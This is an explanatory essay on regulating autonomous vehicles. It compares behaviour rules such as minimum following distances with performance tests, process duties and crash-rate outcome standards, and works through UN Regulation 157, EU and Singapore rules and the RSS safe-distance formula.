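# Behaviour rules and outcome standards in the regulation of autonomous vehicles

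## What a vehicle rule can fix, and who enforces it

An autonomous vehicle is a car, van or lorry that a computer drives for at least part of a journey. The hardware and software that do the driving form an automated driving system, or ADS. Cameras, radar and often laser scanners measure the surroundings. The software uses those measurements to work out what the nearby objects are and where they will probably move, chooses a path and a speed, and sends commands to the steering, brakes and motor, many times a second. Developers build each ADS for an operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which it is supposed to work.

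Most people in the field classify driving automation using a scale from SAE International, an engineering standards body. As the Congressional Research Service's *Safety Considerations for Automated Passenger Vehicles* (2026) explains, a Level 2 car can steer and hold its speed, but a human must supervise it at all times. Level 3, which first reached buyers in 2021, drives itself in certain conditions and needs a human to take over when those conditions end. Level 4 needs no human driver within the conditions it is designed for, and robotaxi services in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta and other American cities use it. Level 5, which nobody has deployed, would drive anywhere. The term automated driving system (ADS) covers Levels 3 to 5.

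A regulator can specify how an autonomous vehicle must drive, for example how far behind another car it must stay. It can also limit the harm these vehicles may cause and let the manufacturer decide how they drive. Some regulators compare the automated driving system with a careful and competent human driver. Some approve the manufacturer's safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Choosing an approach is harder than it would be for brakes or seat belts because the law has long regulated cars and drivers separately.

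### One regulator for the car, another for the driver

In the United States, a federal agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), sets safety standards for new vehicles, enforces them and manages recalls. The states license drivers, write and enforce traffic laws, and regulate insurance and liability, according to NHTSA's *Model State Policy*. European countries divide the work similarly, with common technical rules for vehicles and national traffic codes for drivers.

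Enforcement is divided the same way between drivers and vehicles. A police officer tickets a driver for following too closely. A federal engineer who finds that a model's brakes fail the required test opens a case that can lead to a recall of every car of that model. Neither needs to know much about the other's work, because the federal standards are written for cars with a capable human driver and the traffic laws for cars that obey their driver.

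Neither assumption holds for an ADS. In *A Regulatory Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Deployment and Safety*, Vincent (2021), a former chief counsel of NHTSA, pointed out that the federal standards do not cover the system that decides when to brake, turn or accelerate, because a human had always made those decisions. Vincent added that the agency's work to adapt the old standards to driverless cars did nothing to ensure that an ADS drives as safely as a human. That work dealt with matters such as how to interpret a mirror requirement in a car with no human driver.

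In *Autonomous Vehicles and Federal Safety Standards*, Fraade-Blanar and Kalra give an extreme example. A manufacturer could, without special permission, sell a car that meets every federal standard but drives into the nearest wall. NHTSA would soon have the car off the road, but the standards would not have helped the agency judge it.

Fraade-Blanar and Kalra argue that regulators cannot keep the old division by checking the car as a car and then giving the ADS a driving test, because the two are completely integrated. NHTSA's exemption process illustrates the problem. A manufacturer whose design departs from a standard can ask to sell up to 2,500 such vehicles a year, usually by showing that they are as safe as conforming ones. In 2004 three manufacturers won permission to sell motorcycles with the rear brake on the left handlebar instead of under the right foot. The comparison made sense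 there because it was about whether a rider could control these motorcycles as safely as ordinary ones. With an ADS there is no human driver to hold constant, so showing that a camera gives as wide a view as a mirror proves little if the software misreads the picture.

Meanwhile, the existing standards hinder designs that don't need controls for a human driver. Of the 73 federal standards in force when Fraade-Blanar and Kalra wrote, 33 referred to the driver. Companies can petition for exemptions, but by March 2026 NHTSA had granted only one to a commercial ADS vehicle under its main procedure and was reviewing one other company's petition, according to the Congressional Research Service.

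The division also leaves it unclear who may fill the gap. Software that keeps a certain distance from the car ahead is part of the vehicle, which would make it a federal matter, but it is also driving, which the states regulate. NHTSA's *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures* held that the traditional responsibilities should stay largely unchanged, and urged the states to let the federal government alone regulate the safety design and performance of these systems. Yet federal law displaces a state's vehicle rule only where the two conflict, as Vincent notes, and there was no federal standard for driving decisions. NHTSA had by then accepted that software can count as the "driver" for federal purposes, as Government Technology's *DOT Lays Out Role for States in Regulating Self Driving Cars* reported when it covered the 2016 federal policy, but this settled only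 how to read a word in the old standards and did not create a standard for driving.

### Approval before sale, or a declaration by the manufacturer

Countries also differ on when the authorities check a vehicle. Europe and Japan require type approval before a vehicle can be sold. The manufacturer submits a representative vehicle and its documents, a technical body tests the vehicle against the regulations, and a government authority approves the type. The manufacturer then has to show that production vehicles match the one that passed.

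Under the United States' self-certification system, a manufacturer declares that its vehicle meets the federal standards and starts selling it. NHTSA can later obtain and check vehicles or equipment, request information and open an investigation, which generally takes between 4 and 18 months, according to the Congressional Research Service. It can require a recall if a vehicle fails a standard or has a defect that poses an unreasonable risk, even if no standard covers it. The 2016 policy raised the possibility of moving to government certification before sale, which Traffic Technology Today called perhaps the biggest change in the policy, but the country has kept self-certification.

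This difference in timing has a large effect when a technology is new. Under type approval, an authority with no regulation for automated driving has no basis for approving the system, so the manufacturer must wait for a rule or obtain an exemption. Under self-certification, a company that keeps the steering wheel and pedals can certify the car to the existing standards and put an ADS in charge without waiting for a new rule, subject to state law. Most American Level 4 vehicles have reached the road this way. European regulators therefore had to specify what an ADS must do before they could allow one on the market, while American regulators could postpone the question.

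### Following distance in American traffic law

Lawmakers have written the rule against following too closely many times. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Authorizing Automated Vehicle Platooning, 2019 Edition* (2019), a guide from a free-market think tank, collected the versions in every American state and territory. The most common version for cars contains no number. The California Vehicle Code's *Section 21703* (2024), for example, unchanged since 1959, forbids a driver to follow "more closely than is reasonable and prudent", given the speed, the traffic and the state of the road.

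Two states set the minimum following gap in seconds. The Utah Code's *Following another vehicle* (2018) and the Alaska Administrative Code's *Following too closely* both require at least two seconds. The Code of Alabama's *Following Too Closely* (2023) instead requires 20 feet for each 10 mph of speed, which works out to about 1.4 seconds at any speed. At 60 mph, a car covers 88 feet a second, so Alabama's minimum is 120 feet, about two thirds of Utah's 176.

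*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) analyses the economics of this choice. In Kaplow's sense, a rule's content is set before people act, while a standard's is set afterwards, when a court or official applies it to what somebody did. A required following gap of two seconds is a rule, and a requirement that the gap be "reasonable and prudent" is a standard. Rules usually take more work to create, because somebody has to find out what the right number is. Standards take more work to use, since each driver has to guess what the words demand and each court has to work it out again. In an old Alabama case that OpenJurist reproduces, a Mr Couch stopped for a parked car and a driver named Donahue ran into the back of him. The question of whether Donahue had been following more closely than was reasonable and prudent went to a jury after the collision.

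Kaplow adds that people are more likely to do what the law wants if they can easily find out what that is before they act. This matters more for an ADS than for a human. A person can drive without ever putting a figure on "prudent", but an ADS's software determines its following distance, whether an engineer entered a number or the software learned the behaviour from training data, and the distance will be much the same in every car that runs that version. The developer therefore has to decide in advance what "reasonable and prudent" means. If the legislature doesn't choose a number, the developer has to, and a jury may later disagree with that choice.

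Numerical rules also fit some situations badly. Utah's two-second following rule does not apply in congestion when traffic moves at less than 35 mph, in funeral processions, or to the following vehicles in a platoon, a group of vehicles that coordinate their speed and braking by radio. The two-second gap allows for the time a human driver takes to notice and react, and a radio link removes most of that delay. By mid-2019, according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute, 20 American jurisdictions had exempted commercial platoons from their following-distance rules.

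Utah, Alaska and Alabama all kept the "reasonable and prudent" standard alongside a numerical minimum for following distance. A driver who stays exactly two seconds behind the vehicle ahead on an icy road can therefore still break the law. Anyone programming an ADS for Utah has to satisfy both the numerical rule and the standard.

### Four kinds of rule

Traffic law is only one of the places where a following distance can be set. The National Academies' *Conceptual Framework for Regulatory Design*, a chapter in a 2018 report on safety regulation in high-hazard industries, classifies regulations in two ways. A regulation requires either a means, such as installing a certain valve, or an end, such as keeping emissions below a limit. It also targets either one cause of the problem (micro) or the problem itself (macro). Together these distinctions give four categories, and following distance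 fits into each of them.

| Kind of rule | Following distance written this way | National Academies' category |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour rule | The ADS must stay at least two seconds behind the vehicle ahead. | Micro-means |
| Performance test | At 60 mph, behind a target that brakes to a halt at a stated rate, the ADS must stop without touching it. | Micro-ends |
| Process requirement | The manufacturer must analyse the hazards of close following, justify the gap it chooses, monitor near misses and revise the gap if necessary. | Macro-means |
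| Outcome standard | The fleet may cause no more than a stated number of injury crashes per million miles. | Macro-ends |

These rules set different requirements for the same car. Suppose one vehicle follows another at 60 mph and both brake equally hard. They need the same distance to stop, so the gap only has to cover the ground the second vehicle travels before it starts to brake. A human who takes a second and a half to brake covers 132 feet, which is more than Alabama's minimum following distance, so a human following at that minimum would hit the car in front. An ADS that brakes after half a second covers 44 feet. It could follow at 50 feet and pass the performance test while breaking the behaviour rule by a wide margin. A car could also keep a two-second gap for years and then fail to brake when it has to. UN Regulation 157, the international rule for automated lane keeping, contains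 both minimum following distances and tests.

Under the process requirement, the manufacturer must carry out the analysis, but it may choose a gap of one second or four, and no particular result is required. The National Academies say regulations of this kind "literally tell firms how to manage themselves". To enforce the requirement, a regulator has to judge whether the analysis is any good, which it cannot do by timing the gap.

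An outcome standard gives the manufacturer the most room, since the limit covers every kind of crash together. A fleet that follows closely but hardly ever runs a red light might still meet the standard. The National Academies describe a federal regulation that already works this way, though not for safety. NHTSA sets an average fuel economy for a manufacturer's whole fleet and leaves the weight, engines and shape of the cars to the company. But a laboratory can measure fuel consumption in a short test, whereas an injury-crash rate appears only after a great many miles on real roads. Most macro-ends commands are general duties or liability for harm, which set no numerical limit and impose a penalty after something has gone wrong.

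Any of the four kinds can be a rule or a standard in Kaplow's sense. A limit of so many injury crashes per million miles is a rule, although most people would call it a standard, because the number is set before the fleet drives. "Do not follow more closely than is prudent" is a standard, although it governs behaviour. Choosing to regulate outcomes rather than behaviour therefore doesn't settle whether the law should fix its content in advance.

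### Why the labels mislead

The table lists the two-second gap as a means, but an engineer could fairly object that the rule sets a result for the software to achieve and leaves the method open, including the choice of radar or cameras, the braking force and the code. To somebody who counts crashes, the gap is a method of preventing rear-end collisions, and possibly a poor one.

*Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead, 2004), a summary of a workshop with officials from a dozen American agencies, defines a performance standard as one that specifies the outcome and leaves the measures to the regulated firm. One of its examples supports the engineer. A tightly specified rule requires railways to keep vegetation at least three feet from the track, while a loose version requires only that the plants not become a fire hazard or block the view. Both count as performance standards,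 so a rule requiring a two-second gap between cars seems to count as one too.

The same article explains that both descriptions can be right because one can judge a standard's flexibility only in relation to its ultimate goal. An airline has wide discretion under a duty to prevent injuries from plane crashes, but much less under a duty to give aircraft enough engine power to climb quickly, even though that duty also specifies a result rather than a particular engine. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) later listed closeness to the regulatory goal among the features that make one performance-based rule work quite differently from another.

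In US vehicle law, NHTSA's performance standards require a vehicle to achieve a stated result in a test, such as stopping within so many feet, rather than to stay below a crash rate. The law requires these tests to be objective. In *Washington v. Department of Transportation*, a petitioner argued that NHTSA had overstepped its authority by requiring antilock brakes, since that dictated a design. The appeals court agreed that the agency should generally set performance standards and not design specifications, but it upheld the requirement and remarked that the distinction was much easier to state than to apply. The White House budget office has taken a stricter line. *The Performance of Regulatory Performance Standards*, published in The Regulatory Review, quotes the office's view that calling a rule a performance standard is misleading if there is only one feasible way to meet it.

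Writers on automated driving add further meanings. Fraade-Blanar and Kalra want a "performance-based" system in which the number of vehicles a company may sell depends on crash rates and other evidence from the road. Vincent uses "performance standards" for requirements that the vehicle make safe decisions, which comes close to a behaviour rule. The National Academies found that some regulatory professionals even apply the phrase to management duties. A call for performance-based regulation of autonomous vehicles could therefore mean any of the four kinds of rule.

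A vehicle rule can regulate the gap the software keeps to the car ahead, whether the car stops in time, or the rate of injury crashes. The gap and the brakes together determine whether the car stops in time, and the results of many such moments add up to the crash rate. A rule on a later step gives the manufacturer more freedom, but the regulator must wait longer to find out whether anyone has broken it. An inspector can use the vehicle's log to check a two-second gap after a single drive, and a track test can show before sale whether the car stops in time. A limit on injury crashes can be checked only after a fleet has driven far enough for some to have occurred.

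## The case for writing driving behaviour into the rules

Under a behaviour rule, such as a requirement to keep a two-second gap, a manufacturer knows what the law requires before it writes any software. Kaplow saw this advantage in rules generally.

A numerical minimum following distance, applied to every firm, also stops firms from competing by driving closer than that. Following closely has small commercial advantages, since other cars cut in less often and passengers arrive slightly sooner. If each firm chooses its own gap, the most cautious one is at a disadvantage.

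Anyone with the right recordings can also check the time gap. An ADS continuously measures its own speed and the distance to the car ahead, and dividing the distance by the speed gives the gap. Researchers already make such calculations with figures from UN Regulation 157, without having to wait for a crash. *Grounding Vision-Language Models in Driving Semantics* (2026) applies the regulation's thresholds for following distance and lane changes to driving datasets, and *A Diversity Analysis of Safety Metrics Comparing Vehicle Performance* (2023) uses the regulation's minimum distance as a pass-or-fail measure.

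One argument for writing driving behaviour into the rules is that a numerical requirement can cover situations that no test covers. Seiniger, in *Automatic Braking Systems and Blind Spot as Examples for New Approaches*, explains why passing a few tests is not enough for software. Traditional vehicle regulations describe a few tests very precisely and require only that vehicles pass them. This works for mechanical structures because they deform more in harder impacts, so a structure that passes the hardest test will also pass milder ones. Software, however, may brake correctly in the hardest test and fail in an easier one. Manufacturers can also tune it to the test, as the 2015 emissions scandal showed.

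Seiniger, of Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute, favours stating the requirement as a table or formula that covers the whole operating range and letting the authorities test any point in it. The UN regulation on emergency braking for heavy vehicles already does this. Heavy lorries and buses must avoid hitting the vehicle ahead at closing speeds of up to 70 km/h. From a closing speed of 80 km/h they may hit it at no more than 28 km/h, and from 90 km/h at no more than 42 km/h. A 2018 EU regulation lets authorities in other member states retest an approved vehicle under conditions they choose, so tuning a system to one laboratory's tests has become risky.

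That example limits the speed of impact and leaves the braking to the manufacturer, so it is a performance requirement. Seiniger thinks this approach gives manufacturers more freedom of design. The argument supports having a number that applies everywhere, but it doesn't show that the number should govern behaviour. But a minimum following distance, which does govern behaviour, also applies everywhere, because it holds whenever a car follows another.

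### The UN's table of time gaps

UN Regulation 157 contains the best-known set of behaviour rules for an ADS. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which drive a car within its lane while the driver stays ready to take over. Drivers may use them only on roads that ban pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic, which mostly means motorways. The original version, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No 157* (2021), applied to passenger cars at up to 60 km/h, which in practice meant cars in motorway queues.

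The minimum following distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap:

d = v × t

Here d is the distance in metres, v is the speed in metres per second and t comes from the table below. The amended version that took effect in January 2023, the United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023), added the columns for buses and lorries.

| Speed (km/h) | Time gap, cars and vans (s) | Distance (m) | Time gap, buses and lorries (s) | Distance (m) |
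|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.4 |
| 10 | 1.1 | 3.1 | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 1.2 | 6.7 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 30 | 1.3 | 10.8 | 1.8 | 15.0 |
| 40 | 1.4 | 15.6 | 2.0 | 22.2 |
| 50 | 1.5 | 20.8 | 2.2 | 30.6 |
| 60 | 1.6 | 26.7 | 2.4 | 40.0 |

For speeds between the rows, the manufacturer interpolates linearly. At 45 km/h (12.5 metres per second), the time gap for a car is 1.45 seconds, so the minimum distance is 18.1 metres. Below 7.2 km/h, a moving car must still keep 2 metres.

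From 10 km/h upwards, a car's time gap is one second plus a hundredth of a second for every km/h. A constant time gap would be enough if the car and the one ahead always braked equally hard. If the car behind brakes less hard, it needs extra distance that grows with the square of the speed, and a time gap that rises steadily with speed provides that distance.

In addition to the table, the ADS must meet a performance requirement. It must not hit a car ahead that brakes as hard as it can, unless that car has just cut in and left less than the minimum distance. A manufacturer whose car brakes poorly may therefore have to set a following distance longer than the minimum.

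### Cut-ins and lane changes

When another car does cut in, the ADS has to avoid a collision if the time to collision exceeds a threshold. Time to collision is the time until the two cars would touch if neither changed speed. The threshold in seconds is:

closing speed / (2 × 6) + 0.35

The closing speed is in metres per second, and the 6 is a deceleration in metres per second squared (m/s²), equivalent to hard braking on a dry road. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) turns this rule into a simple driver model that waits 0.35 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s². During the wait, the gap shrinks by 0.35 times the initial closing speed. Braking then brings the closing speed to zero over a distance equal to the square of its initial value, divided by 12. Adding the two distances and dividing by the initial closing speed gives the threshold in the formula.

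Suppose an ADS is travelling at 60 km/h and a car moves in front of it at a steady 40 km/h. The gap closes at 5.6 metres per second, so the threshold is 0.81 seconds, or 4.5 metres. If the gap is larger than that when the other car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking, the ADS must avoid a collision, provided the other car's sideways movement had been visible for at least 0.72 seconds. The manufacturer may decide how the ADS does so, which means this rule, like the emergency-braking table, sets a result by formula.

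The 2023 version also allows the system to change lanes, and its rule for this governs behaviour much more directly. The ADS may not make a car approaching from behind in the other lane brake harder than 3 m/s², and the gap between them must never fall below the distance the ADS travels in one second. An ADS at 100 km/h therefore needs a gap of about 43 metres to pull out in front of a car doing 130 km/h. The regulation assumes that the other car starts to brake 0.4 seconds after the ADS begins to cross the line, if its driver could see the ADS moving sideways for a second beforehand. The gap shrinks by 3.3 metres during the delay and by 11.6 metres during the braking, and 27.8 metres must remain. Without that second of warning, the assumed delay is 1.4 seconds and the ADS needs 51 metres.

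If its rear sensors detect no car in the lane, the ADS must still assume that one is just beyond their range, travelling at 30 km/h above the speed limit, capped at 160 km/h. This is a small example of a regulator specifying what an ADS must assume about something it cannot see.

### Speed and detection range

The regulation also limits a car's speed according to the distance at which its sensors reliably recognise an object. The manufacturer declares this distance, and a technical service, the body that carries out approval tests, checks it. A system with a top speed of 60 km/h needs a range of at least 46 metres. The minimum rises to 60 metres for 80 km/h, 90 metres for 100 km/h and 150 metres for 130 km/h.

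These figures are based on braking at 5 m/s². A car doing 130 km/h needs about 130 metres to stop, which leaves 20 metres, or just over half a second of travel, for the system to recognise the object and start braking. At 60 km/h the car needs 28 metres to stop, and the remaining 18 metres give the system slightly more than a second. When fog shortens the detection range or a slippery road lengthens the stopping distance, the ADS has to lower its top speed until it can again stop for a stationary vehicle.

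Unlike the following-distance table, this rule rewards better equipment. A manufacturer that installs longer-range sensors may offer a higher speed, whereas the table requires 26.7 metres at 60 km/h whether the car reacts in a tenth of a second or a full second.

### What happened above 60 km/h

Germany proposed raising the speed limit for these systems from 60 to 130 km/h in September 2020, before the original regulation had taken effect. According to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021), most of the European delegations that spoke were fairly supportive, as were China and South Korea. Switzerland opposed the increase, and Japan, Canada and the United States did not support it. The higher limit took effect in January 2023 for systems that can change lanes automatically to reach a safe stopping place when the driver doesn't respond.

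When the drafters raised the speed limit, they did not extend the time-gap table, which still ends at 60 km/h. Above that speed, the United Nations text requires the ADS to keep the minimum following distance set by the country where it is driving. If the drafters had continued the table's pattern for cars, the minimum gap at 130 km/h would have been 2.3 seconds, or 83 metres.

The reason is implied in the minutes but not stated. In February 2021, during a discussion of heavy vehicles, the South Korean expert remarked that traffic rules governed the time gaps. That spring, Japan and a Korean research institute both submitted papers on the minimum following distance, according to the document list in GlobalAutoRegs' *Special Interest Group on UN R157* (2021). By September the British expert was reporting that the group's work on following distances at higher speeds was "in line with traffic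 rules", according to the minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2021). Most likely the delegates regarded the gap at motorway speed as a matter for national traffic codes. An ADS has to obey those codes anyway, and a UN number might have contradicted some of them. If so, the table stopped where it did because of the old division between the vehicle regulator and the traffic authority.

National codes often set no numerical following distance. Germany requires lorries to keep more than 50 metres apart on motorways at speeds above 50 km/h, according to an overview from CEDR, the association of European road directors. German traffic law gives no exact distance for cars, although driving instructors teach a two-second rule. Iceland has no regulation that sets a following distance.

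Where figures do exist, they may mark the point at which penalties become severe and be a poor guide to safe driving. *Safety distance*, a page on the Austrian government site oesterreich.gv.at, warns drivers that a gap of 0.2 to 0.4 seconds can lead to a recorded offence as well as a fine. At 130 km/h that is 7 to 14 metres, but a car programmed to follow at 15 metres would still be too close. UN Regulation 157 would not allow it either, since the ADS must keep a "safe following distance" and avoid hitting a car that brakes fully. But the manufacturer has to work out that distance, so at motorway speeds, where a mistake does most harm, the regulation loses much of the certainty that makes a behaviour rule attractive.

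### General clauses and default numbers in the EU and Singapore

The European Union's rules for driverless vehicles combine numerical requirements with general language. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) covers, among other things, shuttles in a set area and lorries on a fixed route between two depots. In normal traffic the automated driving system must "maintain appropriate distances from other road users", but no table defines "appropriate".

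Numerical limits apply at junctions and in emergencies. An ADS that turns across oncoming traffic should not make other drivers slow down. If heavy traffic leaves no alternative, it must give them at least 1.5 seconds to react and must not make them brake harder than 3 m/s². With that reaction time and braking, a car approaching at 50 km/h needs about 53 metres to stop, a distance it covers in 3.8 seconds at constant speed. The ADS must therefore not turn if the car is less than 3.8 seconds from the crossing point at that speed.

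For cut-ins, the EU uses the UN's approach with different values. It allows the ADS 0.1 seconds to start braking and a further 0.3 seconds to reach full braking force, which together have the same effect as a delay of 0.25 seconds. At a closing speed of 20 km/h, the ADS must avoid a collision if the time to collision is above 0.71 seconds, compared with 0.81 under the UN formula. The threshold rises to 1.32 seconds for a vehicle with standing passengers, because the regulation assumes the vehicle can brake at only 2.4 m/s² without making them fall.

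The EU's parameters are defaults. A manufacturer may use different ones if it documents its own measures and assumptions, shows that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk, and supports the choice with data from vehicles in service. This keeps a bad number from binding every manufacturer, but vehicles from different firms may follow different limits, and an outsider who knows only the published regulation cannot tell which limit applies to a given vehicle.

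*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), an amendment on automated valet parking, caps the speed at 30 km/h and requires the manufacturer to specify the safety distance and the smallest road user that the system can detect.

Singapore put driving behaviour into a technical standard. Technical Reference 68 (TR 68), published in 2019, is a provisional national standard for fully autonomous vehicles, with separate parts on basic driving behaviour, safety, cybersecurity and data formats. Such a standard guides developers and testers and is easier to revise than a statute, but it binds a company only if the authorities make compliance a condition of something it needs, such as a permit.

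### Deriving a safe distance from physics

A regulator that wants a safe distance for every speed could calculate one. In 2017 Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driver-assistance systems, proposed a way to do this called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). As *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) summarises it, a car at a safe distance may accelerate or brake freely within its physical limits. If it gets closer, it must carry out a predefined "proper response" within a set reaction time.

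*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) describes the single scenario that determines the safe distance behind another car. The car in front brakes abruptly, and the one behind must still be able to stop in time. In this example, both cars are travelling at 60 km/h, or 16.67 metres per second.

In this example, the follower takes 0.5 seconds to respond. RSS pessimistically assumes that it accelerates throughout that time, here at 2 m/s². It therefore travels 8.33 metres at its original speed and another 0.25 metres because of the acceleration, or about 8.6 metres in total.

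The follower then brakes. Its speed has risen to 17.67 metres per second, and a car's braking distance is the square of its speed divided by twice its deceleration. If the follower brakes at 4 m/s², it needs another 39.0 metres to stop.

Meanwhile the car in front has been stopping as well. RSS assumes that it brakes as hard as such a car plausibly could, here at 8 m/s², which takes 17.4 metres. The follower can use that distance too, so it comes off the total. The full formula is:

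d = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)² / 2b − u² / 2B

In this formula, v is the follower's speed, ρ is its response time, a is its acceleration during that time and b is its braking. For the car in front, u is its speed and B is its hardest braking. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. The values above give a safe distance of 30.2 metres.

If the follower instead brakes at 6 m/s² and everything else stays the same, its braking distance falls to 26.0 metres and the safe distance falls by 13 metres, to 17.2. The right braking value depends on the tyres, the load, the road surface and how hard the manufacturer is willing to let the car brake with passengers aboard, so physics alone cannot determine it. In this scenario, a car that follows at 17.2 metres because its maker assumed 6 m/s², but manages only 4 m/s² on a wet road, hits the stationary car in front at about 37 km/h.

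| Following distance at 60 km/h | Metres | Seconds |
|---|---|---|
| RSS, follower brakes at 6 m/s² | 17.2 | 1.0 |
| Alabama's statute | 22.7 | 1.4 |
| UN Regulation 157, cars and vans | 26.7 | 1.6 |
| RSS, follower brakes at 4 m/s² | 30.2 | 1.8 |
| Utah's statute | 33.3 | 2.0 |
| UN Regulation 157, buses and lorries | 40.0 | 2.4 |

The UN's 26.7 metres for cars is what RSS would give if the follower braked at about 4.4 m/s². A fixed table therefore also involves a braking assumption, but a hidden one. RSS makes the assumption explicit, so people can argue about it. RSS also accounts for the speed of the car in front, which the table does not include. If that car is doing 40 km/h instead of 60, the RSS distance for a follower braking at 6 m/s² increases from 17.2 to 26.9 metres, while the UN minimum stays the same.

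Assuming the worst about everybody isn't practical. As *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) points out, the following distance would always have to allow for the car with the strongest brakes, such as a race car. Raising the assumed braking of the car in front from 8 to 12 m/s² increases the following distance from 17.2 metres to 23.0. The same paper describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness". That description is fair, and it means that choosing the parameters is a policy decision.

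The formula can also miss collisions that happen before the two cars stop, because it compares only their stopping positions. Koopman and colleagues add a special case for when the following car has better brakes and is still the faster car at the end of its response time. For example, a car at 90 km/h is following a lorry at 72 km/h when the lorry brakes at 5 m/s². The car takes half a second to respond, without accelerating, and then brakes at 8 m/s². The basic formula gives a safe distance of 11.6 metres, but the gap shrinks by 12.5 metres before their speeds match, so a car following at that distance would hit the lorry while both were still moving. A regulator who copied the basic formula into law would have to include the correction too.

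IEEE 2846, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2022, lists the kinds of assumptions a safety model must make about other road users in common traffic situations, such as how hard the car in front might brake. It does not set the values, so two developers can both follow the standard and still keep different distances. It also leaves the follower's own braking, which made the difference between 30.2 and 17.2 metres, to the manufacturer, because it deals with other road users. A law that required RSS or IEEE 2846 without adding numbers would give every firm the same method but still allow different gaps, so it would lose the equal treatment that is one of the main reasons for having a behaviour rule.

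### Numbers that age

Technology improves while the numbers in a regulation stay fixed, and changing them can be slow in the UN system. Germany's proposal to raise the speed limit took more than two years to take effect, even with broad European support. A minimum gap that suits the sensors and brakes of 2021 may be needlessly long for those of 2030, and a firm with much better equipment would gain nothing from having it.

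The cut-in rules give some evidence that numerical limits soon go out of date. The UN's rule allowed a delay of 0.35 seconds, and about a year and a half after it took effect, the EU allowed only 0.25. The two regulations cover different vehicles, however, so better technology may not be the only reason for the change.

Numerical rules can also fail to cover actual road conditions. Regulation 157 requires an ADS that detects no vehicle behind it to assume that one is approaching at no more than 160 km/h, but some drivers on unrestricted German motorways go much faster. A proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2025) would supplement this numerical rule with a general standard, allowing ordinary lane changes only on roads where the ADS can judge and cope with the speed of cars approaching from behind.

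Defenders of behaviour rules can partly answer this objection. The detection-range table ages well because it ties the permitted speed to what the car can do, and the following-distance table could do the same by allowing a shorter gap if a manufacturer proves a shorter response time. The EU's defaults are another solution. But both solutions require the authority to examine each manufacturer's evidence, and a simple number was appealing partly because it avoided that work.

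### Cut-ins, road capacity and judgement

Other drivers are also more likely to move into long gaps. If a 5-metre car moves into the middle of a 26.7-metre gap, the ADS is left with about 11 metres and has to drop back 16 metres to restore the original gap. This takes about 11 seconds if it drives 5 km/h slower than the surrounding traffic, and another driver may have moved in by then.

Regulation 157 makes an exception to its following-distance rule when another car cuts in. The automated driving system (ADS) must then restore its distance "at the next available opportunity" and without harsh braking unless there is an emergency. The 2023 version adds that it should avoid significant string instability, which occurs when each car in a line brakes a little more than the one ahead until the cars at the back come to a halt. These exceptions are sensible, but they make the rule harder to check.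 A recording of an ADS 11 metres behind another car at 60 km/h does not prove a breach, because the inspector also has to know whether the other car had just cut in and whether the ADS had since had an opportunity to drop back. Deciding whether it had that opportunity requires judgement.

The recorder that the United Nations regulation requires does not store the following distance either. It logs events such as activation, requests for the driver to take over, emergency manoeuvres and collisions, with times accurate to one second. The sensors measure the following distance, and a manufacturer may well keep the data, but the regulation does not yet require it to. The argument that anyone can check a numerical limit against recorded data therefore holds here only if the manufacturer has kept the data.

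The loss of road capacity can be estimated for an extreme case. If every vehicle in a lane were a 5-metre car keeping exactly the UN minimum gap at 60 km/h, about 1,900 cars an hour could pass. With the 17.2-metre RSS gap the figure would be 2,700, and with the 30.2-metre gap 1,700. The effect is slight while automated cars are a small share of traffic. It would be serious if they were the majority, because the UN table applies at the speeds at which motorways are already congested. The objection is therefore sound, but only against a particular number. A legislature can choose a shorter gap if it accepts the risk, and if the number is published, the choice is at least made openly.

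The worry that compliance will replace judgement is harder to answer. Legally, the ADS must do more than keep the minimum distance in the table. Regulation 157 also requires it to be free of unreasonable risk, adapt its speed to the weather and anticipate what others will do, and states that the minimum distance does not affect the regulation's other requirements. A car that follows at exactly 26.7 metres on ice may break the regulation, just as a driver in Utah who follows at exactly two seconds may break the law. The regulation also contains models of a human driver for judging which collisions are preventable.

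An engineering team with a deadline will tend to work on the requirements that an inspector can measure. The emissions scandal showed what some manufacturers do once they know what the authorities check. Stating a requirement for the whole operating range prevents a firm from tuning its software to a few test points, but the firm can still tune it to the formula and neglect whatever the formula leaves out. As a safeguard, a clause in both the UN's lane-keeping and emergency-braking regulations forbids the system to switch off or unreasonably change its strategy when conditions fall outside the specified ones. Seiniger considers that clause essential to the emergency-braking rules, but concedes that it is still unclear how the authorities will verify that a system has not changed its strategy.

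## The case for setting outcomes and leaving methods to manufacturers

An outcome standard, such as a limit on injury crashes, is harder to evade than a formula for driving, because a crash counts towards the limit whatever caused it.

The argument for setting such a limit and leaving the driving to the manufacturer starts from what people care about, which is how many are killed or hurt on the roads, much more than how a car avoids hurting them. Manufacturers also know more than regulators about what their software can do, and that software may be safe while driving in ways that would seem strange for a human driver. A method written into law stays in force even after better ones are developed. If all this is true, a regulator that prescribes driving behaviour may hold back safer vehicles for no benefit. But the argument also assumes that the regulator can measure harm soon enough to act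 on it.

Some supporters of this argument responded to a British call for evidence in 2025. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026), which summarises the 80 responses, reports that some respondents wanted assessments to focus on measurable outcomes instead of comparisons with human driving. One suggestion was to require the vehicles to be 10 times safer than human drivers.

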